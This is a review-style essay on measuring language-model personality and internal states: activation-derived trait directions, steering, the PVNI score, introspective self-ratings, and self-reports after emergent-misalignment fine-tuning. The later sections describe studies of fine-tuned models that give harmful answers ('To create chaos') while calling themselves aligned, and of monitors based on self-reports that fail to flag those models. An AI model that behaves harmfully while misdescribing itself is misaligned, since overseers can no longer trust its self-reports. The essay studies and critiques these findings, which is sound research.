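Researchers usually compute a trait direction by contrasting two extremes. Frising and Balcells wanted directions that capture degrees of a trait, so they fitted theirs to Big Five scores for 406 fictional characters with varied personalities. Llama 3.3 70B answered the 50 questionnaire items as each character and briefly explained each answer. As Logan Roy, the media tycoon in *Succession*, it strongly agreed with "I feel little concern for others." As Tony Soprano, it disagreed and mentioned his loyalty to family and friends.

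Frising and Balcells then used the explanations as character descriptions. They put each one in a system prompt, had Llama answer ten ordinary questions in character, and recorded its activations. The answers could show personality on some questions, such as one about a difficult decision, but hardly at all on others, such as one about the primary colors.

For each trait and layer, they fitted a regression:

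score = w · a + b

Here a is the average activation across all characters with the same score, w is the trait direction and b is a constant. The regression fits w and b to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the questionnaire scores.

A close fit is not evidence that the direction measures the trait. Ten items scored from 1 to 5 can give only 41 different totals, so each regression has at most 41 points, while an activation contains thousands of numbers. With that many numbers to combine, a regression can nearly always reproduce the scores exactly, even if they were assigned to the characters at random. The directions therefore have to be tested on other material.

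In one test, Frising and Balcells used adjectives that psychologists associate with the high or low end of each trait. They put the adjectives in prompts and projected the activation at the last token. The projections cleanly separated the high-end adjectives from the low-end ones, especially in the middle and later layers.

They also tested whether the extraversion direction could change the model's answers. Llama was given ten statements, half extraverted and half introverted, and had to choose the five that fitted it best. Steering with a direction computed from activations averaged over the prompt moved its choices steadily from introverted to extraverted statements. The direction computed from the last token, which had separated the adjectives well, did not steer its choices reliably.

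Even the successful direction had narrow effects. When the prompt described an extraverted character, Llama kept choosing extraverted statements however strongly Frising and Balcells steered it. Steering also made little visible difference to open-ended answers, such as a reply to an unhappy customer, though they assessed those answers only by reading them and could have missed small effects. The clear success was on the task of choosing statements, which is a form of self-report, and half of those statements came from the questionnaire used to fit the direction.

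### Why the fit can't confirm the questionnaire

A direction fitted to questionnaire answers can't independently confirm them, because the regression is designed to reproduce those answers, including their errors. If the scores reflect both extraversion and a habit of choosing flattering answers, and the activations carry information about both, the fitted direction will combine them. With a perfect fit, the projection equals the questionnaire score for every character, so if the questionnaire correlates 0.20 with behavior, the projection does too.

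Response bias can affect a direction in the same way. On this questionnaire's emotional stability scale, agreeing with two of the statements raises the score and agreeing with the other eight lowers it, so a character who agreed with everything would score as unstable. If Llama agreed more readily when playing some characters than others, the direction for emotional stability would partly measure the tendency to agree.

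The text in the prompts also links the projections to the questionnaire scores. The character descriptions are the explanations Llama gave for its questionnaire answers, so the activations come from a model whose prompt contains a paraphrase of those answers. A direction could predict the scores by picking up the wording of the description.

A projection that matches the model's self-ratings imperfectly might track its behavior better than the questionnaire does. If the activations represent extraversion clearly and the answering habit only faintly, the projection could filter out some of the habit. Testing this requires measuring behavior, and the projection might turn out to track it worse, since a model could represent what it does and how it describes itself along separate directions.

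It would be better to fit the directions to people's ratings of the characters' personalities, which are available on the website where Frising and Balcells found the characters. These directions would provide a more independent check on Llama's answers than directions fitted to the answers themselves, although Llama may have learned about the characters from similar sources.

### Steering scored with the Big Five Inventory

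*PERSONA* appears to compare steering directly with self-report. It describes ten directions, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and tests them with the 44-item Big Five Inventory. For most directions, the correlation between steering strength and the score on the corresponding trait was above 0.9.

But another model gave the ratings. GPT-4o first rewrote the items as scenarios, the steered model responded to them, and GPT-4.1-mini rated the responses on a five-point scale. The researchers chose this method because models' self-reports often differ from their behavior. Their result therefore shows that steering changes behavior as rated by another model. Since a study of language models can use the BFI-44 without self-ratings, it is worth checking who gave the ratings.

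The high correlations also say little about how much the behavior changed. In another test in the same study, GPT-4.1-mini scored responses from 0 to 100 at four steering strengths. The last column gives the correlation between strength and score:

| Direction | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 | 0.98 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 | 0.98 |
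| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 | 0.76 |

Steering raised the score for "outgoing" by 74.5 points and the score for "self-interested" by only 16, although the correlations are the same. The researchers attribute the weak effect on self-interest to safety training. The model already scored 93.5 for "dependable" without steering, so steering could hardly raise it.

The combined directions are more informative. Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" directions together raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high but lowered agreeableness. If both directions had merely made the model sound nicer, subtracting one should have canceled much of the other's effect.

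### Placing a model between two extremes

*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) proposes a way to turn projections into trait scores. The method, persona-vector neutrality interpolation (PVNI), estimates where a model's ordinary responses lie between those it gives when told to show a trait and those it gives when told to avoid it.

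The model answers the same questions under a pro-trait prompt, an anti-trait prompt and a neutral one. GPT-4.1-mini rates the pro-trait and anti-trait responses from 0 to 100, which gives two average ratings, s⁺ and s⁻. It does not rate the neutral responses. The researchers average the activations over the responses in each condition, which gives h̄⁺, h̄⁻ and h̄⁰, and calculate

w = (h̄⁰ − h̄⁻) · (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / [(h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) · (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻)]

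PVNI score = s⁻ + w(s⁺ − s⁻)

The weight w is how far the neutral responses lie from the anti-trait average along the trait direction, as a fraction of the distance from that average to the pro-trait average. The earlier suggestion for putting different models on a common scale uses the same fraction. PVNI then converts w into the judge's units.

Take the pro-trait average (4, 5) and the anti-trait average (1, 1) from the first section's example, and suppose the neutral average is (2, 3). The pro-trait average differs from the anti-trait one by (3, 4), and the neutral average differs from it by (1, 2). So

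w = (1 × 3 + 2 × 4) / (3² + 4²) = 11/25 = 0.44

If the judge's average ratings are 20 and 80 and w is 0.44, the PVNI score is 20 + 0.44 × 60 = 46.4. When w falls below 0 or above 1, Ma and colleagues set it to 0 or 1, so the score stays between the judge's two averages.

They compared PVNI with two questionnaires, the 50-item IPIP and the 120-item IPIP-NEO, and with GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of answers to open-ended questions. These are the scores for Qwen 2.5 7B, averaged over ten versions of the questions:

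| Trait | Judged answers | PVNI | IPIP-50 | IPIP-NEO-120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 82.5 | 83.6 | 82.5 | 87.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 90.5 | 87.6 | 60.0 | 72.9 |
| Extraversion | 58.8 | 42.9 | 47.5 | 66.7 |
| Agreeableness | 93.3 | 93.4 | 75.0 | 88.5 |
| Neuroticism | 28.8 | 36.5 | 45.0 | 38.5 |
| **Average gap from judged answers** | | **5.5** | **15.3** | **9.0** |

The last row averages the sizes of the gaps, whether a score is too high or too low. For PVNI, the five gaps are 1.1, 2.9, 15.9, 0.1 and 7.7 points, which average 5.5. The preprint and the published version report the same scores. For Llama 3 8B, all three average gaps are larger, but the order is the same, with PVNI at 9.1 points, the 120-item questionnaire at 18.7 and the 50-item one at 25.1.

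This is about as close as the literature comes to comparing projections and questionnaires directly against judged responses. PVNI appears to perform clearly better, but the comparison favors it in two ways.

### How much the activations contribute

PVNI uses the same judge that rated the open-ended answers, so part of the agreement between PVNI and those ratings is built in, as it is when one judge both filters and tests directions. The judge sets both ends of the PVNI scale, and the activations only determine a point between them.

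For some traits, that keeps PVNI's possible error small. In a test with English prompts, Qwen's average rating for agreeableness was 80.5 when the prompt discouraged the trait and 98.5 when it encouraged it. The judged answers averaged 93.3, so PVNI could not have missed by more than 12.8 points, whatever the activations were.

One way to estimate how much the activations contribute is to leave them out and always use the midpoint between the judge's two averages:

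| Trait | Judge's range | Midpoint | PVNI | Judged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 69.5–98.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 74.0–99.0 | 86.5 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| Extraversion | 15.0–75.5 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 58.8 |
| Agreeableness | 80.5–98.5 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 |
| Neuroticism | 14.0–64.5 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 28.8 |

The midpoints miss the judged answers by 6.6 points on average, compared with 5.5 for PVNI. Across the five traits, PVNI has a correlation of 0.948 with the judged answers, which Ma and colleagues present as evidence of validity, but the midpoints have a correlation of 0.947. Most of PVNI's agreement therefore comes from the judge's ratings, and the activations add little.

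PVNI was closer to the judged answers than the midpoint was on four of the five traits, but five traits in one model are too few to tell whether that was luck. It was further away on extraversion, where the judge's 60.5-point range gave the activations the most room to make a difference.

PVNI's second advantage is that its scores are in the same units as the judged answers. A questionnaire score of 60 may not represent the same amount of a trait as a judge's rating of 60. Using correlations removes this difference. The 50-item questionnaire has a correlation of 0.77 with Qwen's judged answers, the 120-item questionnaire 0.92, and PVNI 0.95. With only five traits, 0.92 and 0.95 are hard to distinguish.

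Even these correlations are less impressive than they look. Every method in the table gives Qwen higher scores for openness and agreeableness than for neuroticism, as one would expect for a polite assistant. Methods that detect this pattern will correlate strongly across traits within one model, but they could still rank two models differently on agreeableness.

### Stability is not validity

Ma and colleagues' main claim for PVNI is that it is stable. Across ten versions of the questions, its standard deviations for Qwen's five traits were between 0.7 and 2.5 points, compared with 5.9 to 18.1 for the 50-item questionnaire. This is an advantage because a measure that changes a lot when someone rewords the questions is hard to use.

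A useful measure has to be stable, but it also has to change when the model's behavior does. A method that gave every model a score of 50 would be perfectly stable. Small variations in wording don't test whether a measure responds to changes in behavior. The fixed ends of PVNI's scale also limit how much its scores can move. If w varies by 0.05 from one version to another, the agreeableness score changes by only 0.9 points.

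The researchers also varied different things for each method. For the questionnaires, they reworded the items or added a line telling the model to adopt a consistent persona. For PVNI, they used different questions or reworded the pro-trait and anti-trait instructions. Adding a persona instruction could change the answers being measured, while rewording the pro-trait and anti-trait instructions mainly changes the reference points.

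The formula also ignores how far the neutral responses lie from the line between the extremes. In the example above, a neutral average of (6, 0) would give the same weight of 0.44 as (2, 3), because both points project to the same place on the trait direction. But (2, 3) is 0.4 units from the line, and (6, 0) is 4.6 units away. In the second case, the model may be doing something unlike either extreme, and "44% of the way" would describe it poorly. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that neutral behavior may not lie along the line. Reporting the distance from the line with the score would help readers spot such cases.

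### Asking a model how it feels

Martorell and Bianchi ran a more independent test, because they built their directions without using the model's ratings of itself. They studied wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For wellbeing, they had each model answer neutral questions, such as one about photosynthesis, once happily and once sadly. They computed a direction from the difference, adjusting it so that entries with very large variance would not dominate.

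The eight models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. Sixty topics were everyday ones, and the other forty were meant to bring out one of the states, such as another rejected job application or a pile of insurance forms.

At each turn of the conversation, the researchers copied it and asked the model in the copy how happy it was right now, from 0 to 9. They asked about the other states in separate copies. The original conversation continued without these questions, so the models never saw earlier ratings.

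The researchers calculated the rating from the probabilities that the model assigned to the ten digits:

rating = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

The rating is the average of the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a model gives 5 a probability of 0.7 and 6 a probability of 0.3, the rating is 5.3, while the most likely answer is 5. The weighted average is useful because models tend to write the same few numbers. For wellbeing, it correlated 0.44 with the projection taken after the question, compared with 0.35 for the most likely digit. Someone who can see only the written answer is therefore likely to find a weaker relationship.

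Martorell and Bianchi compared the ratings with projections from two points. The earlier projection is an average over the model's last reply, before the question. The later one comes from the start of the model's answer to the question. They adjusted for the turn, so that two trends over the course of a conversation wouldn't create a relationship by themselves. The table shows how many standard deviations the rating rises when the projection rises by one standard deviation, averaged over the eight models:

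| State | Projection before the question | Projection after the question |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The ratings barely reflect the model's state before the question. The earlier projection had a clear positive relationship with the rating in 13 of the 32 combinations of eight models and four states, and even in those 13 it explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings. The later projection had a clear positive relationship in 19 combinations, where it explained 13.6% of the variation.

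The difference is likely due to timing. At the start of its answer, the model has already processed the question and is about to choose a digit, so the activations there contribute to the rating. Reading one token instead of averaging over a reply doesn't explain the difference, because projections from a single token at the start of the previous reply were also only weakly related to the ratings, from 0.02 to 0.14.

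The adjustment for turns also matters. Without it, the relationship was significantly negative in 11 combinations and significantly positive in only seven. Over ten turns, the average wellbeing rating rose by 0.70 points while the earlier projection fell by 0.63 standard deviations. For interest and focus, too, the ratings moved in the opposite direction from the projections. Someone monitoring a conversation through the model's ratings could conclude that the model was getting happier while the projection indicated the reverse.

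### What the question changes

As mentioned earlier, a rating question shifts the projections by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about response length shifts them about as much. The size and direction of the shift depend on the state:

| State | Shift after asking about the state | Shift after asking about length |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| Interest | −5.3 | −5.2 |
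| Focus | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| Impulsivity | +3.0 | +2.7 |

So any request for a bare number may lower the wellbeing projection, perhaps because a one-digit answer lacks the warmth of an ordinary reply. Being asked about happiness doesn't seem to be the cause. The directions come from full responses and may not mean the same thing at the start of a one-digit answer.

The rating question also changed the order of the projections, which lowered their correlations, whereas a uniform shift would have left the correlations unchanged. Projections at the start of two consecutive ordinary replies had average correlations of 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the state. Between the start of the rating answer and the start of the next ordinary reply, the correlations were only 0.00 to 0.17.

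The projection that best matches the rating therefore has little to do with the model's state in the rest of the conversation. This makes the stronger relationship after the question much less useful to a user who wants to know how a conversation is affecting a model. The question also reduces the spread of the projections, typically to about a fifth of what it is at the start of an ordinary reply, so each model looks more similar from one conversation to the next.

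The ratings are not very specific either. Martorell and Bianchi compared each rating with the projections for all four states. The matching state had the strongest relationship in only nine of the 32 combinations, and about eight would be expected by chance. The wellbeing rating could therefore track something broader, such as a general positive tone, rather than wellbeing in particular.

### What steering adds

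Martorell and Bianchi tested whether the directions measure the intended states, since a failure to do so could explain the weak results. They steered each model toward opposite ends of a direction and asked a judge which of two replies sounded happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive. The judge chose the expected reply in 63–97% of pairs, depending on the model and state, where guessing would give 50%. They also told the models to reply as happily or as sadly as possible, for example, and compared the average projections. These differed as expected in all 32 combinations, and significantly in 31.

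The directions can therefore detect large, deliberate differences in how a model writes. Unlike the judge tests, the comparison with self-ratings depends on the smaller changes that happen during an ordinary conversation, and the directions might be too coarse to detect them. If so, the self-ratings would look less accurate than they are, because they would be compared with a noisy measure.

Steering also changed the self-ratings in the expected direction, and the change was significant in 25 of the 32 combinations. The average wellbeing rating rose by 2.1 points on the ten-point scale between moderate steering strengths in opposite directions, and the other average ratings each rose by about 0.9 to 1.0.

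This shows that the ratings depend partly on the activations along these directions. But the researchers steered the model while it processed the question and gave its rating, so the result doesn't show that a model can report the state it was in a moment earlier. Ratings that respond to steering may still be inaccurate when the model isn't steered.

### An earlier version with a different answer

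An earlier version of the study, Martorell's *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (2026), reached a much more favorable conclusion, that numeric self-ratings were a viable way to track a model's internal states. It used 40 conversations and worked mainly with Llama 3.2 3B. The Spearman correlations between the projection before the question and the rating were 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for wellbeing, 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus.

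The revised study covers more models and topics, computes the directions differently and uses a different statistical analysis. Trends over the conversation can't explain the whole difference, because the earlier version found correlations of 0.52 to 0.65 for three of the states in the first turn alone.

The analyses treat differences between conversations differently, which is a more likely part of the explanation. The earlier correlations pool all 40 conversations, so differences between cheerful and gloomy topics could produce much of the relationship. The revised analysis allows each topic and conversation its own average rating, so it depends more on whether the two measures change together within a conversation.

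Both approaches are reasonable, but a correlation between conversations is weaker evidence that a model can observe its own state, because the model could infer a plausible rating from the visible text, as a human reader could. To test for this, researchers could have a different model read the same conversation and guess the first model's ratings. If the guesses match the projections as well as the self-ratings do, the self-ratings are not evidence that the model has special access to its internal state.

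The revised study deserves more weight because it is larger and its analysis is stricter. But its figures are averages over eight models, and some models may do better than others. The change between versions is a reason to distrust any single high correlation between self-ratings and projections until someone has repeated it with different topics and a different way of computing the direction.

### States and traits

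These results concern passing states, while most personality questionnaires ask about lasting traits. The answer to "How happy are you right now?" can change at every turn, but "I get stressed out easily" describes what usually happens. A model's ratings of itself could fail to track small changes during a conversation and still correctly show that it is usually more impulsive than another model.

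Projections and ratings can also agree within each model but disagree between models. Suppose model A's projections in three turns are 1, 2 and 3, and its ratings are 6, 7 and 8. Model B's projections are 7, 8 and 9, and its ratings are 2, 3 and 4. Within each model, ratings and projections are perfectly correlated. But B has the higher average projection and the lower average rating, so which model appears to have more of the trait depends on the measure.

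Martorell and Bianchi's analysis can't settle the question for traits because it examines variation within each model. A comparison across models would need a common scale for the projections. PVNI's weight w could serve as that scale if it were used without the judge's ratings, which could otherwise create the agreement. The comparison would also need far more than eight models, because a correlation across eight has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant.

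## Testing self-description after fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is a hard test for self-reports because the training changes a model's behavior without giving it any description of itself. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a chat model trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers have since produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and wrong answers to trivia questions. One model trained on wrong trivia answers replied "To create chaos" when asked what its mission would be if it had total agency.

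Two studies that share an author, Anietta Weckauff, reach different conclusions about whether such a model will describe itself as harmful.

### A correlation of 0.79 across 15 models

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, started with three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano). They trained one copy of each on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and another on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code. They then tried to reverse the effects by training those six models on the same questions with correct answers, or on tasks with secure code. This gave them 15 models, including the three originals.

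To measure behavior, they gave each model 320 prompts that invited insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. They sampled ten responses to each prompt and kept the one that GPT-4.1 judged most harmful.

The self-rating combined four formats. The model chose between words such as "harmless" and "harmful", placed itself on a scale from 0 to 10, and rated how well a statement described it. The fourth format was indirect. The instructions said, for example, that harmless agents answer in French and harmful ones in German, and the researchers recorded which language the model used. Both measures run from 0 to 1:

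| Training | Harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across the 15 models, each treated as one observation, harmfulness and self-rating had a Spearman correlation of 0.79. The models are three originals and their descendants, so they provide less evidence than 15 unrelated models would.

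Much of the correlation also comes from the training stage, since the harmful training raised both measures and the repair lowered both. Vaugrante and colleagues list the two scores for each model. The ordinary correlation between them is also 0.79, but it falls to about 0.52 when the average for each stage (original, harmful, repaired) is subtracted. Among the six repaired models alone, the Spearman correlation is about 0.4. Neither figure is statistically significant with so few models.

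Developers would most want to check the repaired models, but self-ratings were misleading for two of them. Correct trivia answers lowered the full model's harmfulness from 0.80 to 0.18 and its self-rating from 0.64 to 0. In the nano model, harmfulness fell only from 0.73 to 0.60 while the self-rating fell from 0.63 to 0.17, so a developer relying on the self-rating would have concluded that the repair had mostly worked.

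### Self-knowledge or another wrong answer

The trivia models may have called themselves harmful because they had learned to give wrong answers, and "harmful" is the wrong answer for a model that normally calls itself harmless. This would make their self-ratings correlate with their behavior even if they had no knowledge of that behavior.

Some details fit this explanation. The trivia models rated themselves most harmful when they had to pick one of two words, and least harmful when they had to give a number. In hypothetical scenarios about causing harm, they chose the harmful option 92% of the time, compared with 19% for the insecure-code models. A researcher could test the explanation by asking the trivia models about a different AI system that is plainly harmless. If they call that system harmful too, their self-ratings are weak evidence about the models themselves.

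Vaugrante and colleagues accept that training may teach a model to describe itself as misaligned without any introspection. They recommend using self-reports only to complement tests of behavior.

They also gave the models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard human questionnaire with 36 statements about values such as care and loyalty. On their scale for care, −0.5 is the most caring score and 0.5 the least. The original models averaged −0.43, the trivia models 0.15 and the insecure-code models −0.37. So the insecure-code models endorsed caring for others almost as strongly as the originals, although their worst responses were much more harmful.

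### Models that produce harmful answers and call themselves aligned

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six narrow datasets, one at a time. They tested behavior with 350 questions. GPT-4o mini scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and they counted an answer as harmful if it scored above 3.

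For the self-report, the researchers gave each model descriptions of two AI systems and asked which it more closely resembled. One pair described a cautious system that challenged stereotypes and another that thought gender equality was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the descriptions, and the researchers asked each model about 150 pairs, ten times each.

| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts |
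|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports and bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The first three models are called "coherent-persona" because their self-descriptions match their behavior, and the other three are called "inverted-persona". The security model had the highest rate of harmful answers but never chose the misaligned description.

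Repeating the test with Llama 3.1 70B produced the same split, though it was less extreme. The models trained on financial, sports and medical advice chose the misaligned description 95%, 81% and 76% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned one 99%, 90% and 86% of the time.

The percentages may exaggerate how consistently the models answered, because the researchers took a majority vote over the ten attempts at each pair. If a model chose the misaligned description in 80% of attempts, that description would win the vote on about 97% of pairs.

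Counting the worst of ten answers also makes the contradiction look sharper than it may be. If a model has the same probability p of a harmful answer at every attempt, the share of questions with at least one harmful answer in ten is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

With p = 0.10, this gives 65%, the figure for the insecure-code model. With p = 0.30, it gives 97%. The true averages are probably higher because some questions are more likely than others to produce harm, but a model with these results could still give harmless answers most of the time. If so, "aligned" is a defensible answer to the question of which system it more closely resembles.

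However, that wouldn't explain the split, because the coherent-persona models gave harmful answers about as often as the security and legal models but described themselves in the opposite way.

### How far the two studies disagree

The two studies agree better on graded ratings. Weckauff and colleagues used the same four formats as the GPT-4.1 study and reported ratings for "aligned or misaligned", where 1 is fully misaligned. Their inverted-persona models scored 0.28 to 0.41, while Qwen without fine-tuning scored 0.04. In the GPT-4.1 study, the insecure-code models averaged 0.40 on the same question, and the original models averaged 0.05.

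Both studies found that fine-tuning on insecure code moves a model's self-rating well away from its parent's but leaves it on the aligned side of the scale. Whether this counts as self-reported misalignment depends on what the rating is compared with. A monitor that flags self-ratings above 0.5 would miss all three inverted-persona models, while one that compares each model's rating with its parent's would flag all of them.

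Comparing a fine-tuned model with its parent can also flag models trained on harmless tasks, because that training changes self-descriptions too. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ordinary tasks such as school mathematics. After long training with standard methods, the models agreed more with statements expressing "Dark Triad" traits, which include manipulativeness and callousness. Two methods that restrain the training more produced no significant change. The standard methods also made the models easier to trick into giving harmful answers, so at least some of the flagged models would have been worth investigating.

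### How pooling domains can hide the failures

A high correlation across fine-tunes can coexist with self-ratings that are useless in half the domains. Suppose a researcher tests two untrained parents and six fine-tunes, with these invented scores:

| Models | Harmfulness | Self-rating | r among the fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parents | 0, 0 | 0.05, 0.05 | |
| Three fine-tunes on financial, sports and medical advice | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 1.00 |
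| Three fine-tunes on code, security and legal advice | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0 |

Across all eight models, the correlation is 0.81. But in the second group of fine-tunes, the self-rating doesn't indicate which model is most harmful. The most harmful model in that group (0.8) rates itself lower than the least harmful model in the first group (0.4).

The pooled figure is high partly because the parent models score low on both measures and the first group's ratings are perfect. Adding more parent models, or repaired models that had returned to normal, would raise it further without improving the self-ratings for security or legal advice. The 0.79 from the GPT-4.1 study covers only two kinds of training data, which is too narrow to estimate how often such failures occur.

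### Recognizing harm and recognizing oneself

Weckauff and colleagues checked the split with a second task. They showed each model one of its own answers beside an alternative answer to the same question, and asked which it would be more likely to write. The coherent-persona models picked 88–99% of their own highly harmful answers, but picked their own harmless answers no more often than chance. The insecure-code model picked 97% of its own harmless answers and 14% of its harmful ones.

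The researchers had the untrained Qwen write a harmless alternative to each of the model's harmful answers and a harmful alternative to each harmless one. A model can therefore complete the task without recognizing its own writing. If it always chooses the harmless option, it will pick as its own all of its harmless answers and none of its harmful ones, which is close to what the insecure-code model did. The task confirms that the two groups choose opposite descriptions of themselves, but it largely repeats the same question with different materials.

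*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also supports this reading. In that study, models had to tell their own summary of a news article from one Claude had written, with neither summary meant to be harmful. After training on harmful financial or medical advice, Qwen 2.5 32B did little better than guessing. So the same kinds of training that led Qwen to claim its harmful answers left it nearly unable to recognize its own style.

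Tagade and colleagues also asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times. Most of the misaligned models often failed to name themselves or their developer, and their answers fell into many unrelated groups. The researchers conclude that this training mostly breaks up a model's normal identity rather than replacing it with a consistent evil one. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code seemed unaffected until they added an instruction to respond in a Python string, after which it showed the same confusion. Self-reports from such models may depend heavily on the wording of the question.

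The split between coherent and inverted models disappeared in a third task, which asked each model to predict how harmful a judge would find its answer. All six models guessed too high for their harmless answers and too low for their harmful ones, and their guesses improved only a little when they saw the answer first. These errors could mean that the models' standards are distorted, but any model that guesses poorly and stays near the middle of the scale would make the same errors.

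### What might cause the split

Weckauff and colleagues start from the idea, developed by Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic, that training teaches a model which character it is playing. An assistant that gives dangerous advice is probably malicious, and a malicious assistant would call itself misaligned. If this is right, a model can describe itself accurately without access to its internal states, because it is only staying in character. This explains the coherent-persona models well. For the other models, the researchers suggest that training strengthened the traits behind harmful behavior but not those behind self-description.

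They attribute the split to the subject of the training data, but the datasets also came from different sources. The financial, sports and medical datasets came from one earlier research project, the security and legal datasets from another, and the insecure code from a third. The datasets may differ in how obvious the harm is, in length or in tone, and any of these could affect whether a model describes itself as malicious. Comparing medical and legal datasets written by the same people to the same instructions would help separate the effects of subject and style. The researchers say they don't know which properties of the data matter.

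Self-description can also change while behavior barely changes. In another experiment, the team trained Qwen first on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious, then on harmful advice. The resulting models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the advice, but gave harmful answers about as often. A difference in self-rating between two fine-tunes may therefore come from earlier training that changed how the models describe themselves.

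### Separate directions for harm and self-assessment

Weckauff and colleagues looked for the split in the models' activations. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer and computed two directions in each fine-tune, at every eighth layer. The harm direction is the mean activation of answers that the judge scored 3 or higher, minus the mean activation of answers that scored lower. The self-assessment direction is the mean activation when the model rated itself misaligned, minus the mean when it rated itself aligned. They divided both by their lengths, so the cosine of the angle between them is simply the dot product:

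cos = d_harm · d_self

The cosine was close to zero in every model, so the two directions are nearly at right angles. Adding a multiple of one to an activation would hardly change the activation's projection onto the other. The researchers take this as a sign that the models encode harmful behavior and self-assessment independently, so one could change without the other.

The researchers also trained probes to classify the answers from the activations. They scored the harm probes by the chance that a randomly chosen harmful answer gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. These probes scored between 0.75 and 0.95, and the self-assessment probes scored above 0.9 on the equivalent measure. Results were erratic when the researchers used the harm probes on self-assessments, or the reverse.

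The researchers call this analysis preliminary, with good reason. Two unrelated measurements would also be expected to give directions at nearly right angles, since two random directions in a space of 5,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within 0.03 of zero. The two sets of answers also differ greatly in form. One contains paragraphs of advice, and the other contains single words, digits or sentences in French and German. Since the researchers averaged over the answer itself, the self-assessment direction may partly reflect which word or number the model wrote. That would explain why the self-assessment probes already worked well in the early layers. Taking the reading just before the answer begins would be a better test.

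The angle between d_harm and d_self can't explain why some models admit to misalignment and others don't, because it is the same in both groups. Suppose d_harm = (1, 0) and d_self = (0, 1), which are at right angles. If training shifts the average activation by (3, 4), both projections rise, as one would expect in a coherent-persona model. If training shifts it by (3, 0), only the harm projection rises. Explaining the difference between the groups would require measuring how far each model had moved from its parent along both directions.

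The comparison between models is more useful for choosing a measure. The medical model described itself as misaligned and the legal and security models didn't, yet its harm direction had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 with theirs. The harm probes also performed better than chance on every other model. An internal reading might therefore detect harmful behavior in models that deny it, though these probes were applied to answers that a judge could have scored directly. Trait-space monitoring, developed by Nghiem's group, takes its readings before the model answers.

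### One hundred personality adapters

The largest comparison of a questionnaire with behavior in fine-tuned models comes from *Personality in weight space*, an unsigned online project about the Big Five that hasn't been peer reviewed. Its page *Behaviour* reports results for 100 adapters, which are small sets of weight changes that can be added to a model, in this case the small chat model Qwen3.5-4B. According to a draft write-up, *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), each adapter was trained on one adjective from a standard Big Five list, with ten adjectives for each end of each trait, such as "kind" and "unkind" for agreeableness.

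Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each adapter's answers to 24 open-ended prompts from 1 to 7 on all five traits, without knowing which adapter had written them. Each adapter also answered the 44-item Big Five Inventory. The correlations across the 100 adapters were:

| Questionnaire scale | Judge's scale | r | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Extraversion | 0.40 | < 0.001 |
| Conscientiousness | Conscientiousness | 0.32 | 0.001 |
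| Openness | Intellect | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Agreeableness | Agreeableness | −0.15 | 0.14 |
| Neuroticism | Emotional stability | −0.23 | 0.02 |

The two scales in the last row run in opposite directions, since a model that reports more neuroticism should seem less emotionally stable. The correlation of −0.23 is therefore weak agreement, equivalent to 0.23 if both scales measured stability. This assumes that the project did not reverse the questionnaire's neuroticism scores, and its other results support that. Adapters for calm adjectives had slightly lower scores than those for anxious ones, and adapters that agreed with more statements had higher scores. Agreeing with everything raises the score on the original scale, which has more forward-keyed than reverse-keyed items, but would lower it on a reversed scale.

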